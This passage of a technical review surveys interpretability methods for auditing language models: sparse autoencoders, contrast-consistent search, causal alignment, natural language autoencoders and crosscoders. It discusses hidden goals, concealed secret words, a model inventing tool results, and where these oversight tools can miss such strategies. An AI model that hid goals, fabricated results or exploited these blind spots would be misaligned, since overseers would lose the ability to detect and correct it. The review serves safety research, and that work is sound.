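Extra information can restore uniqueness. Suppose the researcher also records the neurons on a second kind of text, where the variance of s₁ is 4 and that of s₂ is still 1. The covariance of t₁ and t₂ is then (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so the 45-degree pair is correlated on this text. Every other rotation also gives a correlated pair, except rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, which only swap the variables or flip their signs. Interventions also help, because forcing s₁ to a new value changes one variable of the true pair but both variables of a rotated pair. Comparable results exist for nonlinear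 mixtures, but they require more environments and further assumptions.

Researchers can easily intervene on a network or run it on other texts. But overwriting a neuron changes an unknown mixture of variables, and comparing two kinds of text helps identify a variable only if that variable behaves differently between them. For example, the comparison doesn't help identify a strategy that is inactive in both.

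### How many features can be active at once

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rely on sparsity instead of independence. Whether this is enough depends on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with no weight equal to zero, comes to zero. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, give the standard condition. If at most m features are active and

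spark(D) > 2m,

then each activation has only one sparse code. To see why, suppose that two different codes gave the same activation. Their difference would have at most 2m non-zero entries and would produce zero, so 2m or fewer directions would be linearly dependent, which the condition rules out.

The three directions in a plane from the earlier SAE example, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), add up to zero, but no two are linearly dependent, so their spark is 3. Because 3 is more than 2 × 1 but less than 2 × 2, a single active feature is recoverable but two are not. For example, the activation (1.5, 0.87) equals 2d₁ + d₂, but also d₁ − d₃ and −d₂ − 2d₃.

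Most SAEs allow only non-negative entries, which rules out all of these codes except 2d₁ + d₂. But an SAE also has to learn the directions. When one feature is active at a time, the activations lie along three rays, so the directions are easy to identify. When two are active, the activations can fill the whole plane, and any other three directions 120 degrees apart would reconstruct them all with at most two positive entries each. Good reconstruction and sparsity would then not be enough to identify the original directions, though the density of points might help.

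Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, adapt a theorem for the case where the dictionary is unknown. If two dictionaries both satisfy the spark condition, and both rebuild a rich enough set of activations perfectly with k active features each, they must be the same up to order and scale. For a dictionary of size M, the set in the theorem has

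n = k × (M choose k)²

activations. That is nine for three directions with one active at a time. For 4,096 features with 40 active, it is more than 10¹⁹⁴. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem gives no assurance about a real training run, which also never reaches perfect reconstruction.

Two more recent results are closer to how SAEs work. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a simple SAE can learn the right directions and still return the wrong values. In one example, three features with values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, and the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. No decoder could recover the true values, because 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation. Cui and colleagues also prove that an SAE recovers the true features in the limit where they are so rare that two almost never occur together, if the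 dictionary is large enough and no two directions point partly the same way. SAEs are normally used far from this limit. If 40 of 4,096 features are active at a time, each is off 99% of the time on average, but whenever one is active, 39 others are too.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) allows many active features but requires stricter conditions on the dictionary and the data. The directions of features that are active together must be close to perpendicular, the SAEs must reconstruct the data well, and the features must occur in varied combinations and strengths. Under these conditions, two SAEs trained on the same distribution learn nearly the same dictionary and codes. The varied combinations isolate individual features, because if two inputs share only one active feature, its direction is the only one that can be made by combining the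 first input's active directions and also by combining the second's.

Features that always occur together can't be isolated in this way. Suppose a model has one feature for concealing a mistake and another for mentioning its supervisor, and they are always active together. If the ratio of their strengths varies, their contributions lie in a plane, and other pairs of directions in that plane can reconstruct them equally well. If the ratio is fixed, a single direction can represent the mixture. An auditor might be able to separate them by finding an input that activates only one, but would first need to suspect that there were two features.

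### Do separate training runs agree?

Researchers rarely know the true features of a language model, but they can train several SAEs from different random starting points and compare the results. Song and colleagues pair up the features of two dictionaries so that the directions match as well as possible, then average the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs. Earlier studies had reported that as few as 30% of features overlapped between runs. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, Song and colleagues got an average similarity of about 0.80 with a TopK SAE, the type that keeps a fixed number of features active. The average hides large differences between common and rare features:

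| Activations per million tokens | Number of features | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

This is a problem for finding hidden goals, because a feature for a rarely used strategy would be near the top of the table. Wang and colleagues tried to improve consistency by training features in a strict order of importance. On Gemma-2-2B, this made roughly the first 1,000 to 2,000 features more stable than in comparable SAEs, but agreement over all 4,096 features was lower.

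Nelson and colleagues prove that even a perfectly stable dictionary can leave the codes undetermined, including which features are active on a given input. On Pythia-160M, they found that two runs of a TopK SAE had an average direction similarity of 0.81, but the overlap between their sets of active features was only 0.40. With 40 active features in each run, that is about 23 in common. Allowing negative entries raised the overlap to 0.63, or about 31 in common. There is a good theoretical reason for this improvement, since ordinary SAEs often need two nearly opposite directions for one variable, and two exactly opposite directions have a spark of 2. With a more powerful encoder, agreement was almost perfect on one set of artificial data but slightly worse than the ordinary SAE's on Pythia.

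Good features can still show low agreement between runs. In one simulation with 80 true features, Song and colleagues gave the SAEs room for 160. Each run contained very good matches for the true features (0.95), but the runs agreed less with each other (0.77) because each filled its spare places differently. Runs can also agree closely on bad features if the training objective distorts them in the same way every time.

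### Feature absorption

Suppose a network represents "dog" with the direction a and "labrador" with a perpendicular direction b, both of length 1. A poodle produces the activation a, and a labrador produces a + b. An SAE with the directions a and b needs two entries of 1 for a labrador, which add up to 2. If it replaces b with the direction halfway between a and b, it can reconstruct the same activation from a single entry of about 1.41. A sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary, whose "dog" feature is inactive for labradors.

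Researchers call this feature absorption. In a well-known example, a feature for words starting with S stays off for the word "short", which has its own feature. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that absorption follows from the objective. At an optimum, no feature can be active only when another feature is active, so an optimal dictionary cannot contain both "dog" and "labrador" in their ordinary senses. It either splits "dog" into separate breeds or has a "dog" feature that stays off for labradors. If the dictionary is large enough, it can split features until every activation in the data has its own and still be optimal.

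Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of features in an SAE for GPT-2 small and found none that broke this rule on the kind of text used for training. Some pairs broke it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One feature that stood for islands and beaches in ordinary text responded to nested indentation in code.

So a network may have a general variable for deceiving someone that no SAE feature tracks. An auditor might find a "deception" feature that stays off for a particular kind of deception that has its own feature, and training more SAEs might reproduce the same gap.

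### An objective meant to find knowledge

Contrast-consistent search looks for one particular variable, whether a model represents a statement as true. This would help an auditor to catch a model whose answers contradict what it knows. Burns and colleagues, who introduced the method, start with yes-or-no questions and give the model each one twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". A probe turns the two activations into probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻. No one tells it the right answers. It learns by minimising

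[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²,

added up over all the questions. The first part is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second part keeps the probe from answering 50% to everything.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this objective is not specific to knowledge. A probe can get the best possible score by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. If the probe sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when a question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't, both parts of the objective are zero for every question. The paper also proves that, under a symmetrical version of the objective, any probe can be changed to give any other set of answers without changing its score.

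These theorems show that such probes exist, but they don't show that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, using film reviews. The probe normally learned whether a review was positive. When the researchers ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, the probe's accuracy on the reviews fell to chance level (50%). In many of the 50 training runs, it predicted the random word perfectly instead. Two standard methods, principal component analysis and clustering, also detected the word.

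In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion, again chosen at random, of a character called Alice, and the methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe might only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched. A third test avoided this problem by leaving the answer for the text in question out of the prompt. In this test, Alice answered questions about the topics of texts but always got companies wrong because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted her wrong answer for companies. The two standard methods mostly gave the right answer, so the failure was less general than in the earlier tests.

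Burns has suggested that only a few features in a model behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Representing what many different people and groups believe would help a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs would be roughly consistent. A model that deceives its user would probably represent the user's beliefs too, and a consistency test could easily pick out those beliefs instead.

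### Rival causal explanations

Interventions might settle such questions, since they test what a network uses and not just what its activations contain. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to check nearly everything. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and had learned to compute whether two inputs differ. A network can do this in many ways: it could compute whether at least one input is on and whether they are not both on, or it could separately detect "only the first is on" and "only the second is on".

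The researchers first searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right answers by themselves. They found 85. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be consistently read as logic gates in 536 ways, which gives about 45,500 explanations in total. They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where the results of interchange interventions always matched the algorithm's. They found 159 such places, including some for each algorithm.

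As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search covered only the sparser circuits. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one perfect alignment with an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four tasks. These are toy networks, and language models may use their neurons more efficiently, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks to show why it would.

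The alignments in that study matched variables to groups of neurons. Distributed alignment search can also rotate the activations first, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction prevents a researcher from using a more complicated transformation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some limit on the transformation, almost any algorithm that solves a task is a perfect abstraction of any network that solves it. They make five assumptions:

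- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and its layers are in a suitable order, to give every variable in the algorithm a place.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, if every input produces a distinct activation, a sufficiently complicated transformation can work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activation, computes the value the algorithm's variable should have, and writes that value into the reserved coordinates. After a swap, it looks up an activation that makes the network produce the answer the algorithm predicts. The transformation then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

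Such a lookup table might be impossible to learn from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues also trained invertible neural networks as transformations and scored them on inputs not used in training. On the matching-pairs puzzle, these transformations reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy in a network with random weights. On another task, Pythia language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed variable was the order of the names. The transformations aligned this variable perfectly with models that had random weights and could not do the task.

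### Groups of neurons in language models

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested uniqueness in trained language models with one to two billion parameters, using two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The intermediate step is Simba, and the answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz replaced the values of 12 influential neurons with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step. The model then preferred "Simba" or its equivalent in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the values of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

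Yavuz tested all 4,096 possible subsets of the 12 neurons. Changing the answer rarely required all 12. In the Lion King case, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in a third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This was true in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only weakly preferred the right answer, and in 4 of the 13 where it strongly preferred it. Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs testing on new data.

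These subsets may all be parts of one mechanism. The neurons' effects roughly added up, as one would expect if a single variable were spread over all of them and a large enough change to any part could alter the answer. Finding four of the neurons would therefore not show that they are the whole mechanism. Yavuz also cites work by Chen and colleagues that found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models, each sparse and faithful to the model's behaviour.

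Another of Yavuz's experiments, on questions about capital cities, shows why controls matter. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect, and the result held for new questions. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other questions changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and there was no sign that this signal carried information about Paris or any other capital.

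### Ways to narrow the choice

Researchers can limit how complicated an alignment may be. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues does not apply if only linear transformations are allowed, and in their experiments with the largest Pythia model, linear alignments became close to perfect only after training, improving roughly in step with the model's own performance. This supports the usual practice of using rotations. But using rotations assumes that networks represent variables linearly, and the Othello researchers would have been wrong to conclude from the failure of a linear probe for "black" and "white" that the model did not represent the board. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how much complexity to allow, but running the same search on a network with random weights is at least an easy way to detect when an alignment is too complex.

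Méloux and colleagues considered choosing the simplest explanation, but simplicity did not single one out in their experiments, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a different algorithm. They think it is more promising to require several kinds of evidence, including a causal reason for leaving out each part of the network that the explanation ignores. Yavuz's swaps between questions and the "Banana" test of Farquhar and colleagues are useful additions. Passing several tests can't prove that an explanation is unique, but explanations that agree on one test often disagree on another.

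Another response is to accept that several explanations may be equally good. Physicists do this with two formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different quantities but make the same predictions. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models use the same algorithm without identifying the algorithm. They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't matter for the task, then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. A score near 1 means the models can't be distinguished by this comparison. They tested hand-built networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Pairs of networks that used different sorting methods scored 0.43 on average, while pairs in which one network sorted and the other counted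 scored 0.01.

How much the choice between explanations matters depends on how people will use them. If two explanations predict the same result for every intervention an engineer might make, the engineer can use either. An auditor has to choose more carefully, because two explanations can agree on every input tested so far and differ on an input that triggers a hidden strategy.

### Unique is not the same as understood, causal or complete

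An identifiability theorem doesn't supply a name for the variable, and its mathematics would be the same if the feature matched no human concept. A feature can also have a convincing label without being a stable part of anything. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting positions, yet which scored close to fully trained SAEs on several common evaluations.

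A variable can be uniquely recovered without being a cause, because the theorems about spark and sparse codes use only the activations. Even if the next layer made no use of a feature, an SAE could still recover it, with the same direction in every training run. Yavuz's neurons are causes but are not unique, since changing them changes the answer, but more than one subset of them has this effect.

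Completeness is the hardest of these to check, because there may be little evidence that a variable is missing. A sparsity penalty adds to the loss for every active feature, so a feature that improves reconstruction only slightly may not reduce the total loss. Dorrell shows that extra features cannot reduce the loss of an ideal SAE once the reconstruction error on every activation is below the weight of the penalty. A variable that only ever changes the activations slightly can therefore be absent from the best possible dictionary of any size, and separate training runs could agree perfectly while all omitting it.

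## Describing activations in free text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations in sentences, whereas sparse autoencoders, factor graphs and weight decompositions return unnamed parts that someone then has to interpret. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

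### How the round trip works

The researchers start with three copies of the same model. One copy, the target model, stays frozen and supplies activations from one layer, often about two-thirds of the way through.

The verbaliser is a full copy of the target model. Its prompt asks it to describe a vector and contains a placeholder token. A language model normally turns every token into a list of numbers before its first layer. The researchers replace the placeholder's list with the activation, multiplied by a constant, and the verbaliser then writes its description as it would write any reply.

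The reconstructor is a copy of the model that ends at the layer the activation came from. It takes the description as input, and a learned linear map with an offset converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

If h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, z is the description and R(z) is the guess, training tries to reduce the average of

‖h − R(z)‖².

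Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 minus this error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. A score of 0.75 means the error is a quarter of the error from guessing the average.

Plain copies of the target model do not work as a starting point, because the verbaliser has never been given an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text cut off at random points and asked it to summarise the features a language model would use to predict what came next. They fine-tuned the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. After this initial training, the fraction of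 variance explained (FVE) is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The verbaliser generates several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor's error on each description determines its reward. Training makes descriptions with lower error more likely, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's style close to that of the warm start. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

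The reconstruction error doesn't measure readability. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

### Answers and unprompted descriptions

Activation oracles also turn activations into text, but they do so by answering questions. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) trained them on about a million examples with known answers. In each example, the oracle had to answer a question about the instructions a chatbot had received, answer a yes-or-no question about a text, or give the words just before or after the activations.

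The oracles could also read fine-tuned copies of the original model. One test used "Taboo" models, which hint at a secret word such as "moon" but never say it. When asked for the word, the oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. But Karvonen and colleagues report that oracles often guess wrongly and do not indicate when they are unsure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by about 10%.

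An auditor using an oracle has to think of what to ask. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, NLA descriptions had mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that they would have thought to ask about it. They also argue that an unprompted mention is stronger evidence than an oracle's answer. If an auditor asks whether the model thinks the user is a Russian speaker, the question suggests the answer, and the oracle can say yes without using the activation.

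An auditor should weigh a statement by how much more often the method produces it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose an oracle answers "yes" 90% of the time when the model represents the user as Russian, and 45% of the time when it doesn't. A "yes" only doubles the odds that it does. If a verbaliser mentions Russian in 20% of the true cases and 1% of the false ones, it misses most of the true cases, but a mention multiplies the odds by 20.

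Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied NLAs to three fine-tuned models, each concealing a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). At positions where the text was identical for all three, the descriptions named the model's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time and another model's word at most 2.8% of the time. A word was therefore at least four times as likely to be mentioned when it was the model's secret. A common worry about such methods, called text inversion, is that they merely reconstruct the surrounding text and guess from that. Text inversion can't explain this difference, because the models were given the same text.

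An auditor still has to choose what to read. The Claude NLAs produce about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens is impractical. In three of Torrielli and colleagues' four datasets, only 1% to 30% of descriptions concerned the relevant threat. They kept about 96% of the success rate while using only 5% of positions, selected from the structure of the chat. But they trained the selection rule on examples of the known threats, so it might miss positions where an unanticipated strategy appears. An auditor who reads thousands of descriptions will also find some alarming ones by chance, which weakens the advantage of unprompted statements.

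### Editing a planned rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an NLA description was causally connected to what Claude Opus 4.6 wrote. They reused the carrot couplet, for which Claude Haiku 3.5 had planned the word "rabbit".

At the end of the first line, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

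Δ = R(edited) − R(original).

They then added this difference to the target model's activation at the line break, which became h + α‖h‖Δ/‖Δ‖, where α sets the strength. When α was high enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. In Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse", using an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. The replacement may therefore have failed in Opus partly because the NLA read the wrong layer.

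The successes might not be evidence of a plan, since a vector made from a text full of mice could promote the word "mouse" whether or not the model had one. Another of the team's edits avoids this problem by replacing "reward" with "penalty" in the descriptions, neither of which names the output. When Opus had a prompt that rewarded even numbers, this edit made it choose odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did.

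### Private codes

The verbaliser and the reconstructor train together, so they could develop a code that only they can decode. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly after each change, and the drop did not grow during training. Shortening the descriptions to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but that also removes ordinary information.

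These tests can detect a code that depends on exact wording or order, but they would miss one that uses false statements, because a good paraphrase keeps the falsehood. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found codes of the second kind in small artificial settings where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor came to rely on false statements to rebuild the activation.

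Dingeto exposed the codes by swapping in a separately trained reconstructor. For the coded facts, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their influence. Nobody has shown that large NLAs contain such codes, but swapping the reconstructor is a stronger test than paraphrasing.

### False claims about the input

NLA descriptions contain many errors. One description of the carrot couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the prompt. Researchers call such inventions confabulations. In the Opus 4.6 NLA, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% for named people or things and 24% for details.

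The errors are usually close to the truth. For example, a description for a text on Korean historical records named a particular record that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, therefore advises reading for themes and checking them by other means. This is sensible, but it makes broad, persistent goals easier to find than brief ones. A strategy that a model represents at only one or two tokens would look much like a confabulation.

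The error rate for the Claude NLAs stayed roughly flat during training. But when Lek, Xia and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models for *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), unsupported claims and writing faults both increased as reconstruction improved. In the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, the input text contradicted or failed to support more than three-quarters of the claims. One text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

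Yet the descriptions also became more informative. Lek and colleagues gave a judge model a description and a question, such as who lent a book to whom. They measured the probability it assigned to the right answer, then repeated the measurement with a description from a similar text that had a different answer. After the warm start, the first probability was typically two to three times the second, and within a few hundred training steps it was three to eleven times the second.

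A claim is "unsupported" here if it does not follow from the input text, but it may still be correct. For example, if a model's activations represent the moon and the text gives no hint of it, a description that mentions the moon is correct but unsupported. Counting unsupported claims therefore can't distinguish fabrications from the discoveries an auditor most wants to make.

The warm start strongly affects how many of an NLA's claims are true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports experiments where Claude wrote altered summaries for the warm start of an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B. When every summary ended with a demand that Carthage be destroyed, reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps. But when Claude wrote deliberately false summaries, 99.3% of the finished NLA's claims were implausible, even though its FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal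 NLA. Even the normal NLA's share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% by the end of training.

The training discards text that does not help reconstruction, but it can keep false text that helps. This is partly because Claude still quoted the end of each snippet correctly in the false summaries. An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each normal summary, the part about the last token, reached 0.67.

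### Statements that identify without explaining

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that the problem is more fundamental than errors about the input, because a description can score well even if it is wrong about what the activation does. Suppose a description mentions words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Those words alone may be enough to identify the activation. The claim about softening bad news improves the score only if it brings the reconstruction closer to the original, and a false claim about the activation's purpose would score just as well if it led to an equally good reconstruction.

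Good reconstruction therefore shows that a description is sufficient to identify an activation, but not that the description is faithful, meaning that the activation plays the role described. Only an intervention can test faithfulness. For example, Lindsey and colleagues had a model name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced its internal feature for Texas with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, as it should if the feature represents the state.

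Dingeto's findings support this concern. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA and changed them one at a time to false alternatives. The reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of the claims. That figure is a lower bound, because a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, it suggests that the general gist contributes far more to the score than the details do.

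The score can also fail to reward a true and useful statement. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations of length 1, pointing up, down, left and right. The best guess of length 1 has an expected squared error of 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of the remaining possibilities. With no description, all four remain and average to zero, so the error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right also average to zero, so the error is still 2.

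Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it remove the noise using the description. For example, if the noisy copy lies between up and right, the description "horizontal" indicates that the original pointed right. On three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that editing the rhymes and rewards changed the model's behaviour. They argue that this shows the words pick out states with causal effects, but not that the words describe those states correctly. A model steered away from "reward" might be responding as it would to a new instruction, so the change in behaviour would not show that it had held a belief about rewards. They also point out that auditors are advised to verify NLA descriptions independently, but a hidden objective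 in an ordinary model has no known answer to check against.

A check is still possible, because an auditor can test what a description predicts without knowing the model's true goal. If a description attributes an omission to fear of a grader, an auditor can edit that clause, steer the model with the difference, and see whether it now reports what it left out. Šekrst and Geld propose almost exactly this procedure. They also propose separate fields for the parts of a description that identify a state and the parts that explain it. It is hard to find an input on which the predicted change would show.

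Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model alongside probes, small linear classifiers that learn to read chosen facts from its activations. The model learns to keep those facts readable, so freshly trained probes can then check the verbaliser's claims. On Pythia-160M, such probes detected 64 chosen words with a score of 0.97 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 in an ordinary model. But someone has to choose the facts before training, so the method cannot protect an auditor against a goal that no one has anticipated.

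### Tests of what auditors need

Reconstruction is a poor guide to usefulness, so *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) introduces tests closer to an auditor's work, using Qwen3-8B as the target model.

They first looked for knowledge that the model has but cannot report well. The tasks were to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a piece of prose, and the native language of someone writing in English. They asked Qwen each question in 32 phrasings, once with the text and once with NLA descriptions of activations from the text. For almost every phrasing, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions. The activations evidently contained information that Qwen did not use when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so this test would not work on a model that strong.

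In another test, Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. A judge had to tell from a description whether the mark had caused Qwen's wrong answer, and the researchers checked by removing the mark. In a third test, a broken tool made a clerical task impossible, and Qwen invented the missing result. Some descriptions of the invented passage contained phrases such as "mock license records". Such phrases caused false alarms in only about 1% of transcripts where Qwen invented nothing.

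The researchers then modified the standard NLA, which reads one layer, by giving the verbaliser activations from 28 layers. The reconstructor still rebuilt only one. The change helped the verbaliser name secret words that were easier to read in early layers, and the modified NLA matched or beat the standard version on most other tests. Adding a learned summary of earlier positions improved the dating of prose but made little difference on other tests.

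They also had a judge model reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they used this reward throughout training, the NLA made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. Using the reward only for 50 extra steps at the end made the claims more accurate, with little loss on the other tests except in detecting concepts that the researchers had injected. The judge ignored claims about the model's inner state because it could not check them. So the reward makes descriptions of the text more accurate but gives no direct reason to trust a claim about a goal.

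The most awkward finding for auditors is that longer training made the descriptions worse at some tasks, even as reconstruction kept improving. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 of 500 steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at dating prose and at naming the method Qwen might have used to solve a mathematics problem, but the NLA kept getting better at naming secret words for most of the training. The score for detecting the influence of the marked option then hardly changed, perhaps because the activation contains little about what the model would have done without the mark.

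Descriptions are limited to 150 tokens, so they have to leave things out. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that, as training continues, information that helps reconstruction more replaces information that helps it less. Without a known answer to test against, an auditor cannot tell whether the stage of training that best reveals a hidden goal has already passed.

### Variables without a word

Many variables that have no one-word name are easy to describe in several words. For example, the variable in Othello-GPT can be described as "belongs to the player about to move". Methods that translate an activation into one vocabulary token at a time can miss such variables. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a question about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. A single-token method returns "black", while the paper's method,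 Concept Lens, returns "black hole". In another example, a model gave the same answer to a consistent puzzle and a contradictory one, but Concept Lens returned "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory one. Swapping in the representation of a different concept also shifted the model's answers in the expected direction.

Free text could in principle define a new variable by its conditions, exceptions and examples, but little in an NLA's training encourages this. The warm start trains it to write the kind of summary that Claude would write, and the style penalty keeps its text close to that style. If the reconstructor can produce roughly the right activation from a familiar phrase, it may learn to fill in the details that the phrase leaves out. An unfamiliar mixture of cues that correlated with accuracy during training might then appear in the text as "accuracy".

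Some information may not reach the text at all. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model with a hidden trigger might be unable to put the trigger into words, even where other methods can detect it. Dingeto found a gap even for ordinary words. After the special training on Pythia-160M, a probe that found as many of the chosen words as the verbaliser was right about 80% of the time, compared with 44% to 63% for the verbaliser. An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 also leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, and a variable that changes the activation only slightly could easily be part of that remainder.

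Text can express a variable that has no name if a combination of familiar concepts defines it in the space available. Nobody has yet shown an NLA doing this for a variable that people did not already understand. One could test this by training a model to depend on an arbitrary rule with no natural name, then checking whether a reader of the NLA's descriptions can predict the model's behaviour on new inputs.

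## Comparing models and perturbing activations

A language model has far more features than an auditor can read, but an auditor worried about one round of training needs to read only the features that round changed. Developers usually train a base model on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, for instance to turn it into a chatbot. Model diffing compares the internals of the two versions. The auditor doesn't have to guess what changed, but a goal the base model already had may not show up as a difference.

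### Crosscoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that can read two models at once. Researchers run both models on the same text and collect an activation from each, h from the base model and h′ from the chat model. The crosscoder turns the pair into a single sparse list of features, f₁, f₂ and so on. Each feature has two directions, dⱼ for rebuilding the base model's activation and eⱼ for rebuilding the chat model's:

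ĥ = Σ fⱼdⱼ + b, ĥ′ = Σ fⱼeⱼ + b′.

Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty:

‖h − ĥ‖² + ‖h′ − ĥ′‖² + λ Σ fⱼ(‖dⱼ‖ + ‖eⱼ‖).

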